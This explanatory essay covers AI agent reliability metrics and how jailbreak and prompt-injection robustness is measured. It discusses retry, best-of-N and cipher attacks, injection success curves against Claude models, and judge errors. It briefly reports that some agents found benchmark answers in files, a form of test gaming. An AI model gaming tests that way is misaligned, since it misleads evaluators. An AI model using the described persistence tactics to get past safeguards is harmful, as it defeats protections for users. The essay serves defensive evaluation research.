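The largest attempt to separate reliability from accuracy in AI agents is a study by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton. In *New Paper*, an essay explaining the study, three of the researchers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, describe accuracy as the rate of failures and reliability as a matter of their nature. This differs from the engineering definition, in which reliability is also a rate.

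Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 tasks that require an agent to browse the web, handle files and reason through several steps. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used 26 of its 50 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in the other 24. Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers set the temperature to zero where a model allowed it, so the remaining variation came from the servers rather than from random sampling.

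In further runs, the researchers had GPT-4o write five paraphrases of each task, with typing errors and abbreviations like those of real users. They also gave each tool call a 20 percent chance of failing and changed the format of dates, field names and other data. After each task, they asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. A judge model searched the records for broken rules. The researchers used the results to calculate twelve metrics, grouped under four headings and each scored from 0 to 1.

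| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated runs of a task all succeed or all fail |
| | Mix of actions | Whether the agent takes the same kinds of action each time |
| | Order of actions | Whether it takes them in the same sequence |
| | Resources | Whether cost, time and computing use stay similar |
| Robustness | Faults | Accuracy when tools fail, divided by normal accuracy |
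| | Environment | Accuracy when data formats change, divided by normal accuracy |
| | Prompts | Accuracy on paraphrased tasks, divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether tasks given 80 percent confidence succeed 80 percent of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether confidence is higher on successes than on failures |
| | Brier score | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and result |
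| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks on which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are when they occur |

The researchers try to remove the effect of accuracy from their outcome metric. If an agent succeeds in a share s of its runs on a task, its score for that task is (2s − 1)². Five successes out of five give a score of 1, and so do five failures. Four successes and one failure give 0.36, and three successes and two failures give 0.04. Of the two imaginary models with 80 percent accuracy described earlier, the one that always fails the same tasks would score 1, while the one that fails at random would approach 0.36 over many runs.

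The robustness metrics work similarly. An agent whose accuracy falls from 80 to 60 percent when users rephrase their requests scores 0.75. One that succeeds 20 percent of the time with either wording scores 1, although it is a much worse agent.

Accuracy varied much more than reliability among the 15 agents in the final results of Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*. Accuracy ranged from 16.7 to 80.0 percent, while overall reliability scores, which average every component except safety, ranged from 0.69 to 0.87. An agent with 27.6 percent accuracy scored 0.76 for reliability, higher than the 0.73 scored by an agent with 52.8 percent accuracy. Over about two years of releases, reliability rose moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than the models before them.

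Consistency was low in several respects. Outcome consistency scores ranged from 0.55 to 0.87. The least accurate agent scored 0.80, higher than most, because it kept failing the same tasks. Agents tended to choose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, possibly because they have more ways to approach a task.

Most agents handled broken tools well. Paraphrased requests caused more trouble, with scores from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues find this surprising because a reworded request seems a smaller obstacle than a failed server. Newer models broke fewer rules, and the most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

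Calibration improved in newer models, but discrimination often did not. According to Princeton University's *Methodology*, a discrimination score of 0.5 means that an agent's confidence is no better than chance at separating its successes from its failures. The most accurate agent scored only 0.54. Its confidence was close to its overall success rate but barely indicated which tasks it would get wrong, so users could not tell which answers to check.

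The conclusion that reliability has lagged behind accuracy is well supported for outcome consistency and discrimination, but less so for the overall reliability score, because its scale isn't comparable to that of accuracy. An agent that fails every task can still score highly for consistency, which leaves less room for improvement than accuracy has. The lag is smaller when improvement is measured by how much of the gap to a perfect score has closed. The most accurate agent's error rate is 76 percent lower than the least accurate agent's, while the gap between the overall reliability score and 1 is 58 percent smaller for the best agent than for the worst.

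The metrics also depend partly on accuracy. An agent that always reports 90 percent confidence gets a Brier score of 0.35 if it succeeds on 20 percent of tasks and 0.83 if it succeeds on 80 percent (higher is better), even though it is no better at predicting which tasks it will fail. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that there are other possible ways to separate reliability from capability.

They also corrected the study after its first release. The original outcome formula had mistakenly given a score of zero to every task whose runs did not all agree. Some agents had also been able to find the GAIA answers in a file or on the web, so the researchers blocked access to them. They report that the general trend remained after they made these corrections and added newer models.

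The study by Rabanser and colleagues does not cover adversarial attacks. Its paraphrases imitate ordinary users and its faults occur at random, so the robustness scores measure average performance rather than the worst case. An agent could score 0.96 on paraphrased prompts and still follow a hostile instruction it finds on a web page. Rabanser and colleagues leave prompt injection, malicious tools and corrupted data to future work, and they expect attacks to affect all four of their dimensions of reliability.

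### Would a capable enough model be reliable anyway?

Some people would object that reliability doesn't need to be measured separately, because a sufficiently capable model will also be reliable. A model that is always right is always consistent, and it can truthfully report complete confidence every time. On this view, developers should focus on capability, and reliability will follow.

Rabanser and colleagues accept that the argument holds for a perfect model but consider it useless for current ones. Agents still fail on many realistic tasks, and researchers keep writing harder benchmarks as models improve. Two agents with the same imperfect score can differ in ways that matter to a user, since one may fail on a known group of tasks and the other on different tasks each day. An agent may also do well on a benchmark but badly when someone rewords the questions.

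A more practical version of the objection requires only high accuracy. If an agent is right 99 percent of the time, users might tolerate the remaining 1 percent even if they can't predict it. In their essay, Rabanser and colleagues list this among the reasons they could be wrong. They answer that high-stakes autonomous work would need an accuracy between 99.9 and 99.999 percent before the nature of the failures stopped mattering, and they doubt that agents based on language models are on course to reach it. They note that extending their early results in a straight line would bring agents to full reliability within three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

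The objection is weakest when there are attackers. A perfect score on a test set shows at most that p(x), the probability that the model fails on prompt x, is zero for the prompts in that set. That would be enough for reliability in ordinary use if the set represented ordinary use well. Adversarial robustness depends on the largest p(x) among all the prompts an attacker could write, and an attacker has good reason to choose one that the testers left out.

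## What happens to a failure rate when an attacker can retry and adapt?

An attacker who gets a refusal can simply ask again. Suppose a model fails on a certain prompt with probability p, and each reply is independent of the others. The model withstands one try with probability 1 − p, two tries with probability (1 − p)², and n tries with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one failure in n tries is therefore

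1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt has a 1 percent chance of success and attempts are independent, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is (0.99)¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the attacker has about a 63 percent chance of at least one success.

| Failure rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
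| 10% | 65.1% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When the failure rate per attempt, p, is small, the chance of at least one failure in n independent attempts depends almost entirely on p multiplied by n. If a developer makes failures ten times rarer, an attacker can cancel the improvement by making ten times as many attempts, which a short program can send. The operator has some control over n, for example by suspending accounts after repeated refusals.

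In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2, an open model from 2023, 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. With one reply to each request, none of their three judges found a failure. With 100 replies to each at a temperature of 0.8, one judge, a model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were, found at least one failure on half of the requests. A keyword judge found at least one on all 50, although some of the replies were incoherent or off topic. The repetition formula also applies to a judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags 1 percent of harmless replies has a 63 percent chance of flagging at least one in 100, so some of the reported failures may not be real.

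### Two models with the same failure rate

The formula describes a single prompt. Across a test of many prompts, the effect of retrying depends on how the failures are spread among them. Suppose two models each have an average failure rate of 1 percent on a test of 1,000 harmful prompts. The uniform model fails 1 percent of the time on every prompt, while the patchy model always fails on ten prompts and never on the other 990.

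| | Uniform model | Patchy model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts that fail when the tester tries each once | about 10 | 10 |
| Prompts that fail both times in two tries | about 0.1 | 10 |
| Prompts that fail at least once in 100 tries | about 634 | 10 |

A tester who samples each prompt once will see about ten failures from either model and can't tell the two models apart. But an attacker who asks for one particular answer 100 times has a 63 percent chance of getting it from the uniform model and a 1 percent chance from the patchy one.

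If a prompt has probability p of causing a failure on each independent try, the probability of at least one failure in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This curve flattens as p rises, so for a given average failure rate, retrying breaks the most prompts when all prompts are equally likely to fail, and the fewest when some always fail and the rest never do. An average failure rate of 1 percent, measured with one sample per prompt, is therefore compatible with anything from 1 to 63 percent of prompts failing at least once in 100 tries. One sample per prompt gives a fair estimate of the average but very little information about what a persistent attacker can achieve.

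The failure rate can also mislead the developer about repairs. Training may remove the patchy model's ten flaws, but the uniform model's ten failures come from random sampling, and another run would produce a different ten. Running the whole test twice is a simple way to tell the two models apart, because the same prompts fail again only if the failures are concentrated in particular prompts.

The patchy model is no safer against an attacker who would accept any of the 1,000 forbidden answers, because that attacker can try each prompt once and expect ten successes from either model.

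Setting the temperature to zero makes a model's failure rate vary more from prompt to prompt, since most prompts then get nearly the same reply on every run. This gives only limited protection against retries, because an attacker can change a few letters in the prompt and in effect get a new sample.

### What repeated sampling has found

Larsen drew twenty replies to each harmful request and also measured how far a tester can trust a single reply. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single reply matched the majority verdict of all twenty on 92.5 percent of requests. When the temperature was fixed, a single reply matched the majority verdict of five replies 98.7 percent of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3 percent of the time at temperature 1.

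Those figures are too reassuring, because a majority verdict is the wrong standard when attackers can retry. If a model refuses a request 13 times in 20, the majority verdict is a refusal, but an attacker who asks five times will get at least one harmful answer about 88 percent of the time.

Larsen found at least one fully compliant reply for 454 combinations of request and model, about 13 percent of the total. For half of these, the expected number of tries before the model complied was two or fewer. These combinations fail more often than is typical for the models, because twenty replies will rarely reveal a request that a model complies with only one time in a thousand.

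Broadwater's April 2026 study began with a calibration on one small open model, Google's Gemma 3N, with 100 replies to each prompt at each temperature. The model failed about 5.5 percent of the time at T = 0, 6.8 percent at T = 0.7 and 7.6 percent at T = 1. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 removed only a little over a quarter of the failures.

For the main comparison, Broadwater tested GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N on about 225 prompts from AIR-BENCH 2024, a benchmark whose risk categories come from government regulations and company policies. Broadwater first imitated an ordinary benchmark by collecting three replies to each prompt at temperature 0. The second round used the same prompts but collected 100 replies to each at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8.

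In the shallow test, 14.4 percent of replies failed on average. Three models failed roughly 7 to 11 percent of the time, and the fourth failed 31.9 percent of the time. 81.7 percent of prompt-model pairs produced no failures.

These two averages show roughly how concentrated the failures were in particular pairings. If every pairing had failed 14.4 percent of the time, about 63 percent of pairings would have come through three tries without a failure. If some pairings had always failed and the others never had, 85.6 percent would have. The observed figure was 81.7 percent, much closer to the second case, as one would expect at temperature zero.

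Many prompts that looked safe after three replies occasionally failed in the deeper test. For most prompts, the estimated failure probability took 20 to 50 replies to stabilize. Models with similar benchmark scores had failure probabilities that differed by up to a factor of two, and some changed places in the ranking.

Shallow testing underestimates the chance that a prompt will ever fail, but not the average failure rate, so Broadwater's conclusion that it systematically underestimates risk is only partly right. If replies are independent trials, as Broadwater assumes, the expected share of failures is the same with three replies as with 100. Three replies are still too few to classify individual prompts, because a prompt that fails 5 percent of the time will produce no failures in 86 percent of such tests. The evidence that shallow testing misses weak prompts is therefore stronger than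 the evidence that it underestimates risk in general.

### Newer models

Broadwater's four models date from 2024 and 2025, and the models that Larsen and Nguyen and colleagues tested are no newer. The closest measurements on newer models concern prompt injection, and many come from Anthropic.

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives results from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan. The table compares them with the repetition formula's predictions, which assume that every attempt has the same independent chance of success.

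| Attempts | Attack success rate for Claude Opus 4.5 | Prediction if all attempts were alike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula works fairly well for ten attempts but badly for 100, probably because some of the attacker's goals are much harder to reach than others and the later attempts mostly go to the hard ones. Opus 4.5 is therefore less vulnerable to persistence than you would expect from its single-attempt rate, but the 63 percent success rate after 100 attempts is still more than thirteen times as high.

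The setting also makes a large difference. According to VentureBeat, injection attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, failed in all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface without additional safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, and the success rate reached 78.6 percent by the 200th attempt. With safeguards, the rate at the 200th attempt was 57.1 percent. The two 200-attempt rates match 11/14 and 8/14, so they may come from a test with as few as fourteen scenarios.

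Few developers publish such curves. A VentureBeat comparison of safety documents from mid-2026 found that only one of four developers, Anthropic, reported how injection success rises with the number of attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, and Google published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models. Anthropic has since reported further progress. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, which includes separate tests against adaptive attackers, lists resistance to prompt injection as the model's largest gain in agent safety. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls Mythos 5.1 Anthropic's most robust model so far on an external injection benchmark.

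### Predicting many attempts from few

Testing every prompt thousands of times takes a lot of compute, so researchers try to predict the result from a smaller sample. The obvious method, trying each prompt 100 times and putting its observed failure rate p into the repetition formula, can miss rare failures. A prompt that never failed in 100 tries gets p = 0, so the tester predicts that it will never fail. If its true p is 1 in 500, it has an 86 percent chance of failing at least once in 1,000 tries.

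Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate how p varies across prompts instead of treating each prompt separately. They assume that the values of p follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two shape parameters, α and β. They choose the α and β that make the observed counts of successes most probable. For a large number of tries, the share of prompts that have not yet failed then shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). If S(n) is the share that has survived n tries, the prediction for N tries is

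S(N) ≈ S(n) × (n/N)^α.

Suppose 40 percent of prompts survive 100 tries and α is 0.4. Increasing the number of tries tenfold multiplies the surviving share by 0.1^0.4, or about 0.4, so roughly 16 percent should survive 1,000 tries and the attack success rate should be 84 percent. A smaller α means more prompts have a p close to zero, so the success rate climbs more slowly.

Feng and colleagues tested their method on 159 harmful requests with three kinds of automated attack, two models (Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4.1 mini) and two judges. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate after 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. The obvious method was off by 12.04 points on average and nearly always underestimated the success rate.

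They also found that the attack that works better on the first try may work less well over many tries. Against GPT-4.1 mini, an attack that makes random changes to letters was less successful at first than an attack by a specially trained model, but overtook it by the fifteenth try. After 1,000 tries, it had succeeded on 93 percent of requests, compared with 75 percent for the trained attacker. A developer who ranks threats by single-attempt success rates may therefore prepare for the wrong attack.

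Other researchers dispute the shape of the curve. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) applies the same method to other attacks and finds two groups of requests, one where the attack succeeds on almost every try and another where it rarely succeeds. For many requests, it never succeeds in 100 tries. A single Beta distribution does not fit that pattern, so the paper adds a group of requests with p exactly zero, which makes the success rate level off below 100 percent however long the attacker continues. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) reports that success does not follow a clean power law in the number of attempts, and uses a log-normal distribution to model the differences between prompts.

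The disagreement is hard to settle with small samples. A prompt with p = 1 in 1,000 will usually get through 100 tries without a failure, just as a prompt with p = 0 would, but it will almost certainly fail at least once in 10,000 tries. Feng and colleagues' predictions are well supported up to 1,000 tries on the attacks they tested, and are more speculative beyond that.

All of these methods predict the results of repeated attempts at a fixed list of requests. A company releasing a model also needs to know how high p will be for the worst prompt once far more people are using the model. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, estimates p for each prompt in a test and extrapolates from the ten highest values. In the study's statistical model, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies the logarithm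 of the highest p by a constant factor.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts fails one time in a million, and the worst of 1,000 fails one time in 10,000. The failure rate has risen from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, so the exponent has shrunk by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will fail about one time in 460, and the worst of 100,000 about one time in 60. A test of 1,000 prompts could therefore produce no harmful replies even though some prompts in wider use will fail regularly.

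Jones and colleagues tried the method on model-written requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, sent to two Claude models and their untuned base versions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. These forecasts are crude but may be accurate enough to warn a developer about a failure that did not occur in the test. In most experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful text, which is quick to compute but may differ from the probability of a useful answer in general.

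Their forecasts also require that prompts in use come from the same distribution as the test prompts and that attackers do not adapt.

### When the attacker adapts

Because attackers look for prompts with a high failure probability p(x), a repair changes the operational profile as well as the model. Suppose three families of attack succeed 30, 20 and 1 percent of the time. A tester who tries them equally often reports an average of 17 percent. The developer then trains the model against the strongest family and cuts its success rate to 0.5 percent. The tester's average falls by more than half, to about 7 percent. But attackers who know which family works best switch from the first to the second, so their success rate falls by only a third, from 30 to 20 percent. If an attacker invents a new family that succeeds 40 percent of the time, that attacker will do better than before the repair, while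 the tester's fixed set of attacks will still give an average of about 7 percent.

Adaptation also breaks the assumption that every try has the same chance. If pₖ is the chance of success on try k, given that the earlier tries failed, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

An attacker who learns from each refusal might have a 1 percent chance of success on the first try and gain one percentage point with each try after that. The chance that at least one of ten tries succeeds is then 43 percent, compared with 10 percent for an attacker who keeps sending the same prompt. The chance per try can also fall. If an attacker starts with their best idea, which has a 5 percent chance of working, and each later idea is half as likely to work as the one before, their total chance of success stays below about 10 percent however many times they try.

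Testers who adapt their attacks have repeatedly broken defences that had passed static tests. Rando and colleagues find this unsurprising because developers build defences for language models ad hoc and have no formal way to analyse how secure those defences are.

### Effort to breach

Computer security researchers faced the same difficulty long before language models. In *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (1993), Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues asked whether engineers could measure security the way they measure reliability. The security ratings of the time, such as the levels in the US Defense Department's "Orange Book", mostly reflected which safeguards a system had and did not measure how often attackers would get through.

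Reliability engineers usually describe a system by its time to failure. For deliberate attacks, Littlewood and colleagues propose measuring effort to breach instead, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. Effort can include money, the attacker's time, skill and experience, and earlier practice on a different system. It can also account for attacks that take almost no time, such as a bribe, where the chance of success depends on the amount offered.

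If E is the effort an attacker needs for the next breach, the security function is

R(e) = P(E > e),

the probability that the system withstands an effort of e. From it an evaluator can calculate the average effort to breach, or the chance of surviving an attack with a stated budget. The repetition formula is a special case. If every try costs the same effort and succeeds with the same probability p, then after n tries R is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 1 percent and one minute per try, the system has an even chance of lasting 69 minutes.

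Owners often want to know the chance of a breach in the coming year, which also requires estimating how much effort attackers will spend in that time. Littlewood and colleagues treat resistance to a given effort as a property of the system, and the amount of effort as depending mainly on who wants to attack it. This separation avoids the problem with a fixed operational profile, because a model's R(e) need not change when it becomes a more popular target.

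They did not claim to have a working measure, and they raised several difficulties.

- **New attacks.** Attackers learn about a system, abandon methods that fail and invent others that its owner never imagined. Nobody can list every possible attack in advance, so security evaluators will never have a fixed operational profile.
- **The direction of the risk.** Attackers who try their most promising ideas first become less likely to succeed with each further unit of effort. Attackers who learn become more likely to succeed. The two tendencies might cancel out, but only experiments can show whether they do. It is also unclear whether unlimited effort would always produce a breach.
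- **Rewards.** Breaches differ in value, and an attacker can gain from failed attempts. Someone who has ruled out half of the possible passwords knows something worth selling, even without having entered the system.
- **Different viewpoints.** The attacker knows which attacks are coming but not whether they will work. The owner may know more about the system but cannot foresee the attacks, and may never notice some breaches. The two can reasonably assign different probabilities to the same event.
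- **Many attackers.** In the simplest model, a hundred people who each spend an hour are as dangerous as one person who spends a hundred hours. Littlewood and colleagues doubt this, partly because attackers may share what they learn.
- **Clusters of breaches.** One discovered weakness may allow many more breaches with little extra effort, so counting breaches as separate events would be misleading.

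The last two apply directly to universal jailbreaks. Finding one may take weeks, but copying it afterwards takes almost no effort. The effort needed for the first breach can therefore differ enormously from the effort needed for the next, and a single average would not describe either accurately.

Measuring effort is hard because an hour of an expert's time is not equivalent to an hour of a beginner's. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment on how to collect the necessary data. A follow-up, *Towards operational measures of computer security: Experimentation and modelling*, covers two experiments on measuring attackers' effort and reward. Littlewood and colleagues also advised starting with systems that need only modest security, because very secure ones suffer too few breaches to study. Some evaluators of language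 models now express effort in dollars, which puts time, computing and skill on one scale but requires a price for each.

### Does unskilled misuse make average rates useful?

Evaluators can reasonably defend publishing average failure rates because most people who misuse a chatbot are probably not experts. They type a forbidden request, perhaps try something they saw online, and give up after a few refusals. For these people, a test with plain requests and well-known attacks may be quite realistic, and a lower average failure rate means less harm.

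Littlewood and colleagues give this reply some theoretical support. If many attackers arrive one after another and each makes only a little effort, the system's owner sees a fairly steady stream of attempts and may be justified in treating breaches as random events with a constant rate per unit of effort, even though no individual attacker behaves that way. Rando and colleagues likewise mention that some researchers think safeguards that work only with some probability could be sufficient.

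Suppose 10,000 people each make three unskilled attempts a month, and each attempt succeeds 0.1 percent of the time. The operator can expect about 30 successes a month. Halving the failure rate brings that down to 15, which is a real benefit if the harm from each success is limited and roughly equal, as with insults or small frauds. The same reduction is much less reassuring if a single success could help someone build a weapon, because the few skilled and persistent attackers then account for most of the risk.

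The average can also change when people learn about new attacks. If a skilled attacker publishes a jailbreak that works half the time, and a tenth of those 10,000 people copy it for their three attempts, about 875 of them will succeed at least once. The number of attackers and their skill are the same as the month before, and the model may be too.

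## Can the tests themselves be trusted?

How much we can trust a failure rate depends on the test that produced it. A test is repeatable if it gives nearly the same result when run again, and valid if it measures what its users say it measures. Psychologists call repeatability "reliability", which is different from the reliability of a model.

A test can give repeatable results without measuring what it is meant to measure. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine a tester who counts a reply as harmful if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone who applied this rule to the same replies would get the same count, but the count would have no bearing on safety. A keyword judge has a milder form of this fault, because it can count a harmless, rambling reply as a successful attack.

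Hong and colleagues found that a judge's scores can depend heavily on how the forbidden behaviour is described to it. They took saved replies from one kind of attack on a small open model, Qwen3-8B, and scored them twice with the same judge, a classifier from the HarmBench test set. This judge reads each reply together with a description of the forbidden behaviour. When the description was the original harmful request, the judge marked 3 to 18 percent of the replies as harmful, depending on which helper model had written the attack prompts. When the description was the full adversarial prompt, it marked 83 to 94 percent of the same replies as harmful. The two procedures can't both be right, even though each might give identical results every time. A different judge, which saw only the replies, marked 27 to 61 percent as harmful. Hong and colleagues had no human labels for these replies, so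 they could not establish which figure was closest to the truth.

### Noise and bias before the judging starts

In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue that random noise and systematic bias enter evaluations when researchers choose the harmful requests, when they run the attacks and when they judge the replies.

Public sets of harmful requests usually contain only 100 to 500 requests, and some researchers test on as few as 40 or 50 of them to save computing time, often without recording how they chose them. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the measured success rate is 50 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 41.7 to 58.3 percent. That interval accounts only for chance in which requests were included, not for random variation in the replies or differences between test requests and real ones.

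A larger set of prompts doesn't help if it contains the wrong requests. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 supposedly harmful prompts from a large comparison of jailbreaks by Chu and colleagues. Without any jailbreak, the reported success rate was 31 percent on Llama 2 7B and 52 percent on Vicuna 7B, another open model. But some of the prompts seem harmless, such as those asking for tips on using adult dating apps or how adult websites charge for subscriptions, so these rates are weak evidence that the models are unsafe. Chu and colleagues also reported success rates above 80 percent on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 for prompts about political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten prompts in that category.

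The details of an attack run can matter just as much. Beyer and colleagues ran one optimization attack against Llama 3.1 8B several times, using different set-ups that a careful researcher might choose. They varied the template that formats the conversation, the tokens the attack could use and the model's numerical precision. The success rate ranged from 71 to 85 percent, and it fell to 47 percent when they left out the system message.

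Many optimization attacks search for a prompt that makes the model begin its response with a fixed phrase of agreement. A model that would normally word its agreement differently is harder to steer towards that phrase, so it appears more robust than it is.

### How a judge's errors distort the success rate

Suppose a tester collects 1,000 replies, of which 100 are harmful. The judge wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless replies (its false positive rate) and misses 20 percent of the harmful ones (its false negative rate).

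| | Judge flags the reply | Judge passes the reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Really harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Really harmless | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

The tester reports a success rate of 17 percent, but the true rate is 10 percent. More than half of the flagged replies are harmless.

In general, let a be the true success rate, f the false positive rate and m the false negative rate. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected reported rate r is

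r = (1 − m)a + f(1 − a).

Solving for a gives the correction:

a = (r − f) / (1 − m − f).

With the numbers above, a = (0.17 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20 − 0.10) = 0.07 / 0.70 = 10 percent.

The correction requires good estimates of f and m. When harmful replies are rare, a small error in f greatly changes the calculated true rate. Estimating f at 5 percent gives a true rate of 16 percent, while estimating it at 15 percent gives about 3 percent.

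Judge errors can also hide progress. If the developer halves the true rate of harmful replies from 10 to 5 percent, the reported rate falls only from 17 to 13.5 percent. A model that never produced a harmful reply would still have a reported rate of 10 percent.

A judge's errors can also create apparent differences between systems that fail equally often. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems, A and B, that both fail half the time, and a judge that is right about 80 percent of the replies from each. The expected measured failure rate is nevertheless 46 percent for A and 60 percent for B if the judge catches 76 percent of A's harmful replies and wrongly flags 16 percent of its harmless ones, but catches 90 percent of B's harmful replies and wrongly flags 30 percent of its harmless ones. Chouldechova and colleagues also cite a similar case from practice, in which researchers found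 that their judges often mistook a distinctive safe reply from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, an error that was rare with other models.

### How often are judges wrong?

The most alarming evidence is in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a study led from the Technical University of Munich. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests to four open models, both in plain form and with four kinds of attack. A screening judge picked out replies that looked harmful, and people rated 6,642 of these on a five-point scale from outright refusal to full compliance. The human raters considered only 1,437 of them, or 22 percent, to be harmful. (The paper prints the percentages for harmful and harmless replies the wrong way round.)

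The researchers then tested four other judges on a balanced sample of 2,746 replies, half of them harmful, so guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. On average, the judges did only slightly better. The HarmBench classifier's accuracy was as low as 45 percent on Llama 3.1 8B's replies to plain requests, but 58 percent on replies from a larger Gemma model.

The researchers corrected the attack success rates by multiplying each one by the judge's precision, the share of flagged replies that are really harmful. In one comparison, this moved the best-of-N attack from the highest success rate to the lowest. Best-of-N makes small random changes to a prompt and may try thousands of versions, which gives the judge thousands of chances to flag a harmless reply.

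Multiplying the reported rate by precision removes false positives but doesn't add back the harmful replies that the judge missed. In the invented example, precision is 80/170, or 47 percent, so this method would reduce the reported 17 percent to 8 percent, below the true rate of 10 percent. The Munich researchers could not count the screening judge's misses because people labelled only the replies it had flagged.

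This selection also makes the other judges look worse than they would in an ordinary test. Most attacks fail, and any judge can easily recognise many of the resulting refusals, but the screening judge had already removed those. The study is good evidence that judges perform badly on replies that have fooled another judge, but not that half of all their verdicts are wrong.

In *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, Mu (2026) tested six judges on two sets of replies that people had labelled, and got much more favourable results. The best judge, JADES, breaks a harmful request into weighted sub-questions and scores the reply on each. It agreed with the human labels on 92.3 percent of one set and 95.2 percent of the other, with false positive rates of 5.8 and 3.9 percent. The HarmBench classifier, which had done little better than guessing in the Munich study, agreed with the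 labels on 88.3 percent of the first set.

The absence of easy refusals can't fully explain the difference, because one of Mu's sets also excluded refusals and the classifier still did well on it. But those replies weren't selected for having triggered another judge, and the models, attacks and human labelling rules also differed. A judge's accuracy therefore depends on the replies it classifies, and may not be the same from one set to another.

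Accuracy can also overstate how well a judge performs when successful attacks are rare. Only 73 of the 330 replies in the set without refusals were successful attacks, so a judge that labeled every reply unsuccessful would be 78 percent accurate. The judge from JailbreakBench, another public test, was 85.5 percent accurate on this set, but about 35 percent of the replies it flagged as successful attacks were not.

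Some judges err mostly by missing successful attacks. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the paper behind FAR.AI's ranking of leading models, reports a false positive rate of only 2.3 percent for its judge but a false negative rate of 23.6 percent. The judge missed 33 percent of successful attacks in biology and 11.4 percent in cybersecurity. If its overall error rates applied to every model, it would make weak models look safer than they are, reporting a true attack success rate of 50 percent as about 39 percent, and strong models look less safe, reporting a true rate of 1 percent as about 3 percent.

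### When a low success rate means the model did not understand

Many jailbreaks rewrite a request as computer code, a cipher or a puzzle, so the model has to decode it before it can comply. If the model can't decode it, it produces something harmless, and the tester records a failed attack.

Hong and colleagues compared replies to the same 100 harmful requests with and without attacks. Ministral-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 55.2 percent of the plain requests but to an average of only 24.8 percent under sixteen attacks. To explain such drops, they counted two kinds of change. An attack can turn a safe answer into a harmful one, or a harmful answer into a safe one. Therefore

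rate under attack = plain rate + newly harmful − newly safe.

| | Plain rate | Newly harmful | Newly safe | Rate under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 55.2% | 8.7% | 38.9% | 24.8% |
| Average of five small open models, including Ministral-8B | 36.0% | 21.2% | 20.3% | 36.8% |
| Average of six models tested through online services | 10.3% | 20.4% | 4.2% | 26.5% |

(Some figures do not add up exactly because of rounding and missing labels.)

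The attacks produced new harmful answers at about the same rate in both groups. But the open models lost far more of their original harmful answers, and Hong and colleagues give examples in which a model answered a plain request but could not understand the rewritten one. Ministral-8B's 24.8 percent is not reassuring, because anyone who wants a harmful answer from it is usually more likely to get one with a plain request. A more capable successor might also be able to decode the attacks.

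Recent results from MLCommons are open to the same doubt. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, tested eight open models with 264 harmful requests and eleven attacks. The average share of unsafe replies rose from 11.08 to 18.65 percent under attack, but it fell for three of the larger models. They suggest that those models may really be robust, may have failed to interpret the prompts, or may have refused because they recognised the form of a jailbreak. The judge or the text generation settings may also explain the drop.

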